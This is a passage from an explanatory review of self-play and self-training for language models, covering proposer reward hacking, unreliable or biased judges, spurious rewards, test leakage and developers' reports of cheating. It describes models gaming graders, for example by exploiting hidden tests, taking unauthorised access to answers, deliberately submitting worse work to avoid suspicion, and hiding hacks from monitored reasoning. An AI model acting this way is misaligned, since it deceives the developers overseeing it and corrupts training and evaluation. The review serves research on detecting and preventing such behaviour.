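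In the plain loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues' rule stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across six loops (the four in the table and two older self-training methods), the models selected by this rule had an average accuracy of 46.3%, against 39.0% in round 15 and 47.2% for the best round of each loop. Stopping when accuracy on a labelled validation set stopped improving did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the rule is mainly useful to developers who don't have labelled data. The rule also needs a small model trained on relevant material. When a run switched from mathematics to programming but kept the old small model, the warning came two rounds after the peak instead of one round before it.

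The researchers used the same small model to reweight individual examples. A question's weight is the amount by which its loss exceeds the previous round's average, or zero if it doesn't. If the average loss was 1.2, a question with a loss of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.3, and one with a loss of 1.1 has no effect on training. They weighted the solver's answers in the same way. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the loop averaged 50.2% with neither technique, 51.3% with reweighting, 52.5% with the stopping rule and 53.6% with both, so most of the improvement came from training less. In the same comparison, R-Zero scored 48.9% and R-Diverse 52.6%.

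### Proposers and guides in theorem proving

Theorem proving is a good place to look for reward hacking by the proposer, because when a proof checker grades every answer, wrong pseudo-labels cannot cause a decline. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They tried to get DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, taken mostly from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics.

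In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem the solver had never proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one, which the solver also attempted eight times. The main run lasted about 200 rounds and produced more than 6 billion tokens, far more than earlier self-play experiments did.

The proposer's reward was the product of two scores. One was 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, but it fell to zero if no attempt succeeded or if the new theorem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. The other came from a *guide*, a copy of the same model that stayed frozen during self-play. It scored each new theorem as

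$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big).$$

Relevance to the unproved theorem ranges from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, while redundancy is 1 if the lemma has unnecessary premises. A directly useful lemma with one simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If complexity is 3 or more, the whole score is zero, as it would be for the same lemma with several unrelated alternatives attached.

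Without the guide, the proposer drifted towards that kind of statement. More than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. This is probably because a proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the three. Such a theorem can be provable even though most attempts fail, because the solver has to find the part that is true, and the proposer is rewarded for this combination. The unguided proposer supplied many more solvable problems than the guided one, yet the solver proved fewer of the original theorems.

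Bailey and colleagues estimated where each run would end up by fitting a curve to the share of theorems proved,

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where C is the number of attempts generated so far, R_0 the starting share and A the eventual limit. The other two parameters set the midpoint and steepness. The fitted limit was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When the researchers refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the limit varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so a gap of 1.6 points is weak evidence by itself. That the guided run was ahead at every stage of training is better evidence.

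The researchers wrote the guide's scoring rules after a long test run in which they read generated problems, identified flaws and instructed the guide to penalize them. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach it the right format. The experiment shows that a model can apply such rules consistently for 200 rounds, but people had to notice what the proposer was doing. Freezing the guide avoided the drift that can occur when a judge trains on its own verdicts, though Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a guide that learns.

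Two simpler designs did worse. When the proposer generated theorems without being given an unproved one, its problems were difficult but useless, and the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A frozen proposer that was given the unproved theorems helped at first, but the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem it wrote, and fewer of them were useful. Even the unguided proposer with its "or" statements did better than the frozen one, so reward hacking slowed progress in this experiment but did not cancel the benefit of training the proposer.

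The full system's eventual limit was about 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. That comparison favours the small model, which had used about 1,900 attempts per theorem, including those on the invented problems. More tellingly, self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved in 4 million attempts. Self-play used 8 million attempts, and made steady progress on these theorems from the beginning.

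The solver can also leave the proposer without reward, because the proposer earns nothing when the solver's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail. If the solver proves a new theorem 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance of including both successes and failures. If the success rate is 1% or 99%, the chance is only 8%. A solver whose outputs have become nearly identical mostly succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt.

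When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common method that compares answers to the same problem, the solver's entropy collapsed, the success rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. Their preferred method, which trained only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proved in at most half its attempts, kept entropy stable.

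### Repetition that varied wording hides

R-Zero's repetition penalty counts shared words, which is a poor test of whether two questions differ. "A farm has chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs" and "A car park holds motorcycles and cars, 20 vehicles with 56 wheels" have few words in common, but both reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56. A proposer can therefore avoid the penalty by changing the animals into vehicles. The penalty also covers only the current batch, so the proposer can reuse last round's questions without penalty.

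Li and colleagues found that the repetition penalty on R-Zero's proposer fell during training even though its questions became more repetitive. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, a 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1% in the third round to 42.9% in the fifth, close to its 42.6% before self-play.

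R-Diverse compares questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with generic names in place of details such as chickens or cars. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to others in its batch, to any single question from an earlier round, or to the earlier questions on average. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training data.

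With these changes, the solver kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6%, compared with 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5% with R-Zero's word-based comparison. The share of duplicates fell only from 59% to 53%. Part of that drop was bound to happen, because the training penalty relied on the same lists of numbers that were used to pick the three earlier questions for GPT-4o to examine. The benchmark scores do not have this problem. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, however, R-Diverse also declined after its eighth round.

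Dineen and colleagues restricted what the proposer could write instead of changing its reward. Their method, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens, except those needed for formatting, and draws a new set for every batch. If a proposer relies on one template, some of the template's words will repeatedly be blocked. Because the blocked tokens keep changing, it can't rely on a fixed substitute either. Raising the sampling temperature would have been simpler, but at 1.5 or above the proposer could not fill a batch with valid questions.

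In the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% of the tokens raised the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8%. The model had scored 38.9% before any self-play, so ordinary R-Zero had gained almost nothing by the fifth round. Two existing methods for slowing entropy collapse reached about 41.5%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the score only from 38.3% to 39.3%, and blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. The 4.4-point gain in the larger model was the best result from four combinations of model and percentage blocked, and anyone using the method would have to tune that percentage.

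A further test measured how useful the questions were outside the self-play loop. The researchers took the final questions from four of the 8-billion-parameter runs, had GPT-5-mini solve them, and kept only those where its answer matched the recorded one. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on questions from vocabulary dropout averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on questions from ordinary R-Zero. This suggests that the dropout questions were better training data even when all the answers were probably right. Most of the difference came from two of the seven benchmarks, and the two models tied on MATH-500.

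### Rewarding what helps the solver

Two tasks with the same success rate can differ greatly in what they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward for tasks that would help the solver with a chosen set of reference problems. The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g is the gradient for a new task with a verified solution and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems, one small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

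$$\eta\,\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the task's gradient and the reference gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't by itself raise the reward. If the solver gets each of two tasks right half the time, the reward is still 0.5 for a task whose gradient is at 60 degrees to the reference and zero for one at 90 degrees.

The researchers tested this reward in Absolute Zero's coding loop with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under Absolute Zero's own reward. The mathematics score varied by almost three points between the three random seeds, about as much as the gain. Computing the gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the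 advantage was about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics. The 32 problems also provided outside information that Absolute Zero does not have.

The experiments in Lean produced a clear case of reward hacking. The proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its reward depended on how well the gradient of its new theorem matched the gradient of the one shown. An exact copy would match best, and by round 75, 96% of the new theorems eligible for reward were close copies, many of them identical except for variable names. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, which is zero when the two statements consist of the same tokens, cut the share of copies to below 0.5%.

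With the novelty score, the solver needed 93 rounds and 40% fewer GPU-hours to match what it achieved in 150 rounds with a reward for difficulty alone. By round 150, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems with the novelty score and 2,010 without it. Each method was run only once, so the 21-theorem gap could be chance.

The proposer may not need training. In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* includes a control run that trained the model only as a solver, though the model's questions still changed because the two roles shared one set of parameters. This run scored 48.0% on mathematics, slightly above Absolute Zero's 47.7%, and 55.0% on coding, about two points below Absolute Zero. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) kept the proposer frozen and used the solver's responses to select among its questions. The frozen model repeatedly rewrites each question. A rewrite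 that makes the solver less certain always replaces the old version, while one that makes the solver more certain replaces it with a probability that falls as the loss in reward grows.

After three rounds, this method was competitive with R-Zero and took 52% to 61% less time, although R-Zero worked through more questions per round in two of the three comparisons. Deng and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the method makes the solver more likely to give the original model's majority answers, as ordinary voting does. Choosing harder questions extends this effect to more questions.

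These results are compatible with those from Lean, where freezing the proposer was clearly harmful. A fixed source can supply a solver with enough questions for three rounds but run out well before round 200.

### Reward hacking, lost variety or wrong answers

The copied theorems and the long "or" statements are reward hacking by the proposer. Both earned reward but helped the solver less than the intended way of earning it. Lean guaranteed that the solver never trained on a false proof. R-Zero's falling repetition penalty is another example of reward hacking, since the proposer reduced the penalty while its questions became less varied.

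The early stagnation that Dineen and colleagues observed in R-Zero was a loss of diversity rather than reward hacking. The proposer settled on a narrow set of questions and failed to keep up with the solver. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the larger one, so most questions had become too easy. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions fell within the range that earns any reward. A proposer that had learned to exploit its reward would have earned far more.

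Wrong answers were also common. The version of R-Zero in the same experiments trained the solver on the proposer's own answers instead of on majority votes. The share of those answers that were correct fell from between 56% and 81% in the first round to between 32% and 39% in the last. GPT-4.1-mini judged about 90% of the questions that passed the ordinary loop's gate to be well posed, but only about 30% to have the right answer attached. If those judgments are roughly right, most of the errors were wrong answers to well-posed questions, rather than the result of ambiguous questions like the one about the apples.

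The effect of wrong answers on R-Zero's decline is harder to determine. R-Diverse kept majority votes as pseudo-labels and changed only which questions the solver saw, which removed the fall between the third and fifth rounds. Repetition therefore explains much of that fall, perhaps because it made the solver practise the same mistakes. If the appendices describe Wang and colleagues' plain loop correctly, wrong labels can't explain its decline, because it used true answers. The shrinking number of correct approaches suggests that the solver lost variety. R-Diverse's decline after round 8 could come from wrong votes, the remaining repetition or both. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train two solvers on the same sequence of questions, rewarding one for matching the vote and the other for matching the true answer.

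## Tests of whether evaluators are independent of the models they grade

An evaluator can lose its independence in three ways. A judge may favour text from its own model family, as when GPT-4o grades a small model that was trained on GPT-4o's answers. A judge may become unreliable during training, either because it learns from its own verdicts or because it fails to keep up with the model it grades. Finally, test questions may leak into the training data, so that a self-training loop seems to teach a model mathematics when the model is only recalling memorised answers.

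### Judges that favour their own family

In the simplest case, a judge recognises its own writing and prefers it, as in work by Panickssery and colleagues that *Preference Leakage* cites. *Preference Leakage* also compares rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Preview was the judge, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, and three Vicuna models, which the researchers treat as students of GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

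The main experiment tests whether a judge favours its "students", the smaller models fine-tuned on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They used base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B because instruction-tuned versions might have been trained on another model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

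Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The *preference leakage score* for models i and j is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}.$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students' scores followed a similar pattern, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs.

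The score measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which of them is biased. Apart from ties, a win for one student is a loss for the other, so both halves of the formula reflect the same disagreement. All the high scores involve Gemini, which may simply have unusual preferences that its student learned. The score near zero for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't rule out bias in them, because two judges with the same preferences would favour the same student.

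The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
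| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a fine-tuned Mistral model wrote the training data for a new Mistral student, so the preference persisted almost undiminished through an extra generation. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models, and a judge that chooses partly at random cannot show as strong a preference.

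Leakage also depended on how the student learned. Students that started from human-written examples and then trained on the large models' choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of only 5.2%. A student seems to pick up a judge's preferences mainly by imitating text, so a loop that uses a model only for comparisons may leak less. When the researchers mixed the synthetic answers with human-written ones, the score rose with the synthetic share, and there was no clear threshold below which the data was safe.

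### Separating bias from quality

A judge might favour its student because the student is better by a standard that the other judge misses. To test this, the researchers had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to change their style, format or wording while keeping the content the same. Removing style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. If the rewriting preserved the content, these drops reflect a preference for surface features. The remaining score could reflect a subtler bias or a real disagreement about quality.

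The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers. Their accuracy on yes-or-no and paired tests ranged from 30% to 53%, so most did no better than guessing. A small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore contained recognisable patterns, but asking a judge whether it recognises a text would not reveal this kind of bias.

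Human judgments separate bias from quality more directly. The researchers collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how often GPT-4 chose its student's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, while asking the judge to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it, so a developer can't rely on paraphrasing alone to make a judge fair.

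### Verifiers that learn from their own verdicts

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, trained a single model to write questions about long documents, answer them and check the answers. As verifier, the model compares each answer with a reference answer that it wrote along with the question. It gives eight yes-or-no verdicts, and each verdict that matches the majority earns a reward. Because the reward is for self-consistency, a verifier that always says yes earns the maximum.

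Yang and colleagues found that errors built up under this reward until the verifier marked every answer correct, a failure they call *self-delusion*. They prevent it with a consistency check, which trains the verifier only on cases where its majority verdict agrees with a simple program that tests whether an answer contains the reference answer word for word. The verifier's votes still count for other answers, such as correct paraphrases that the program rejects.

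The researchers removed parts of this design one at a time and compared average scores on questions about long documents.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Before self-play | 38.2 |
| Full method | 47.2 |
| No training for the verifier role | 46.8 |
| Verifier trained without the consistency check | 45.7 |
| Word-matching program only, no verifier | 44.0 |

Training the verifier on its unchecked votes was worse than not training it. With the check, training it added only 0.4 points, which could be chance, so the check helped mainly by preventing harm.

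The program's result is independent of the verifier's judgment but still depends on the model's knowledge, because the model wrote the reference answer. If the model misreads a document in the same way when it writes the reference answer and when it answers the question, the program and the verifier will both mark the wrong answer correct. The verifier and the program disagreed less often as training went on, but this is weak evidence that the verifier improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had also moved towards questions the program could check more easily.

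Another run replaced the program with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, and the average score was again 47.2. gpt-oss-120b also helped grade most of the final tests, and if this overlap had any effect, it should have favoured that run. The lack of improvement suggests that a small model can do this kind of checking well enough, at least when it has a reference answer to compare with.

### Judges that fall behind

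A judge that does not learn cannot be trained into accepting the model's errors, but the model can exploit the judge's fixed weaknesses. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model proposes factual questions, solves them using a Wikipedia search tool, and judges the answers. The proposer's reward for a question is the entropy of the judge's verdicts, which is highest when half of the answers pass. A pass rate of one half can mean that the question is at the edge of the solver's ability or that the judge is guessing.

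When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's training, the proposer began to exploit this by the third cycle. It wrote extremely difficult or unanswerable questions, on which the judge's verdicts were close to random, and so earned high rewards while the solver stopped improving. The loop's data gate offered little protection because it relied on the same judge. (The paper describes this judge as frozen, although all three roles share one set of parameters.)

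Training the judge on the loop's own questions and answers reduced reward hacking and let the solver improve for longer, but progress eventually levelled off. In the third cycle, adding real data equal to 1% of an existing dataset of questions with known answers to the judge's training raised the solver's accuracy further.

In a preliminary experiment by Sun and colleagues, training worked better when the judge shared its parameters with the solver than when it was a frozen copy of the original model, because the shared judge improved along with the solver. But they tested the judge's accuracy on wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Wrong answers from their own solver may have been harder to catch, since it had been trained to score well with the judge.

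*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If it accepted 90% of the correct answers from both models, filtering would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 2.8 for the weak model and by 1.1 for the strong one.

The survey also describes training on medical questions in which a judge checks each answer against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric points that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later, especially because reward models often do worse on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats, as Liu and colleagues note.

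### Reward models that hack their own training

A reward model can also exploit the score used to train it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a model for picking the right answer, but a guess succeeds half the time. If the model detects the real difference in half the pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct choices are guesses.

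The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques with critiques written by people. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 34% of the time. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is not independent because it assessed its own critiques.

To encourage sound critiques, Wang and colleagues gave the model a bonus for matching human critiques. At first, the bonus depended on how many of the human critic's points the model covered, and the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. The researchers then penalised irrelevant points as well. In long runs, the model began to repeat the same critique, so its bonus rose while its choices between answers got worse. In response, they told the model that scored the critiques to check for repetition.

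Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a second reward model to predict the bonus for examples without a human critique. A frozen version of this model became less accurate as the first model's critiques changed, but a version they kept updating on new critiques, using the human ones as a reference, stayed accurate.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer at all. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Llama 3 70B accepted such responses 81% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5 72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not reliably safer. A likely cause is that these judges respond to signs that a solution is coming, without checking whether one follows. In another study, judges that write out their reasoning were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78% of cases, while verifiers that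 only output a score resisted them.

This weakness matters more in training than in a single test. If a few empty responses earn the reward, training makes them more common, and the judge then rewards more of them. In one run, 94% of the model's outputs became the same short phrase with no answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on the MATH dataset collapsed, mostly to blank outputs, beginning within about 170 steps.

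Errors that a model can't learn to trigger do much less damage. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. But Qwen models can improve on that benchmark even when the rewards contain no information.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

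On average, a model should learn nothing from a random reward. The reward does not depend on the model's answer, so the updates have no systematic direction. The same is true when a model retrains on faithful samples of its own output.

Shao and colleagues argue that real training methods add a bias through *clipping*, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08 and a lower limit of 0.72. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper limit never blocks an increase, but the lower limit blocks some decreases. Over many random rewards, likely tokens therefore become more likely. They believe this strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code.

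*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that clipping mainly changes entropy. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. Some of the apparent gain in Qwen's mathematics models may come from a low baseline, since these models are very sensitive to prompt format and can score much lower without the standard instruction to put the final answer in a box.

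Leaked test questions are another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen the test, which would explain why random rewards helped much less on new problems. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

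However, leakage may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested random and correct rewards on checkpoints from different stages of a model's development. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, also reached high accuracy with random rewards.

One possible reason is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. To test this, the researchers trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, so the answers alone could not explain the difference. They conclude that training can bring out abilities that a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably.

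These explanations are compatible, since training can also bring out a memorised solution. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

In one experiment, researchers trained with a model's own wrong answers, rather than random ones, as the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9 points lower than with the correct key. However, 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. An experiment with "wrong" rewards can therefore still contain a good deal of correct information.

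### Leaked questions in self-training experiments

Zuo and colleagues' voting experiments included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by almost 37 points. Gupta and Joshi warn that leakage casts doubt on all of this model's results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Leakage is unlikely to explain all the gains from voting, because a Llama model in the same experiments also improved on MATH-500, by about 15 points. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings would show how much of Qwen's improvement depended on the votes.

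A model that has memorised a test question may reproduce it, with different names and numbers, in synthetic data used to train another model. Yang and colleagues took the common precaution of removing training documents that closely matched documents in their tests, but a filter that looks for shared text can miss a reworded question. Self-play without human-written tasks has the same weakness, because the benchmark may have been in the pretraining data of the model that proposes the tasks.

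The most direct way to keep test questions out of a model's training data is to use questions written after the data was collected. Wang and colleagues came close to this by using only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before their base model. But new tests are often small. AIME has 30 problems a year, and for a model that solves 40% of them, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A new benchmark may also reuse old questions, so it helps to check whether the model can complete its questions from memory.

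Testing several model families is equally important. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so researchers could easily mistake a peculiarity of Qwen's pretraining for a general property of reinforcement learning.

When no program can check the answers, a test also needs a judge with a different origin from both the training judge and the model that wrote the training data. Wang and colleagues trained one model with their critique-based reward model and another with a reward model trained only on choices, then had four outside models compare the results. All four preferred the first model, but its lead ranged from 5 points with Qwen3 Max as judge to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro, so a study with only one judge could have reported either figure.

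Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey found that nine leading models provided only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the effective number of votes among n judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation ρ between judges is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3.

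Shared weaknesses can also mislead a separate judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict, then tested the models with a stronger "gold" judge. The models learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. People still need to read some of a model's answers when it does this well with every automated judge.

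## Developers' reports of reward hacking, and how it passes to later models

Developers and outside testers read some of the largest models' output and have found reward hacking there too. A hack can also pass from one model to the next. If a developer trains the next model on all the solutions that passed their tests, the training data includes those that passed by cheating.

An invented example shows how quickly cheating can build up. A coding model cheats in 10% of its attempts. Cheating always passes the tests and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so cheats make up 22% of the solutions that pass. If each new model is trained on the previous model's passing solutions and cheats at the rate found in them, the share reaches 41% after two rounds and 63% after three. The share grows faster on harder tasks, and on an impossible task every solution that passes is a cheat.

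### What developers and testers have found

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples of reward hacking from several companies. METR, an organisation that tests models before release, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A filter that rejected only implausibly good results could have missed that solution.

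Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is not itself hacking, but Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some of the reward had depended on that representation.

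Some newer models rarely cheat on particular tests. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google found that Gemini 4 Carbon attempted to cheat in 0.4% of cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and never succeeded. The difference between attempts and successes matters in a training loop because a failed cheat earns no reward and does not pass the filter. However, Google could count only the cheating it detected, and the true success rate could still be above zero if there were few runs. For example, no successes in 500 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

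Such reports show that reward hacking happens in the largest training runs. They are a poor guide to how common it is, because developers choose what to look for and what to publish, and testers use different tasks and definitions of cheating. The causes are also hard to establish. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) points out that most of the recent cases were discovered after the fact, in proprietary models that are too expensive to retrain for an experiment. Without a second run that differs in only one respect, an outsider can't tell whether a hack came from a faulty task, a weak grader or earlier training data.

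Developers have published especially little about training tasks that models wrote. It is therefore unclear whether tricks like those that proposers learned in small self-play experiments, such as writing long theorems whose parts are joined by "or", also appear in commercial training.

### A misplaced penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this reasoning was accidentally subject to a penalty for taking shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more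 common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, with 46 unmentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement that had not happened. (This is a rough calculation, because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not to confirmed hacks.)

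In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Silent hacks are also harder to remove from training data. A developer might filter out every solution whose reasoning mentions a hack. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacks, and the same share of them were silent as at the start of Google's run, hacks would make up 1.2% of the remaining data. With 126 hacks and the silent share from the end of the run, they would make up 5%. The next model would learn from these examples to hack without mentioning it.

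### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

A model can score well by doing what its developer wants or by doing what it expects the grader to reward, and its behaviour is the same as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, call the disposition to do the second *reward-seeking*. To measure it, they changed what a model treats as true about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

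They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one test, the first copy's documents stated that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the second copy's documents stated the reverse. Each preference had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on it, so the model could not imitate an example.

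If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers double}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers single}),$$

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)) and the other party always has the opposite preference. A positive value means that the model sided with the grader.

The test needs the second party because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In a preliminary test without it, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers checked the two-party version on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

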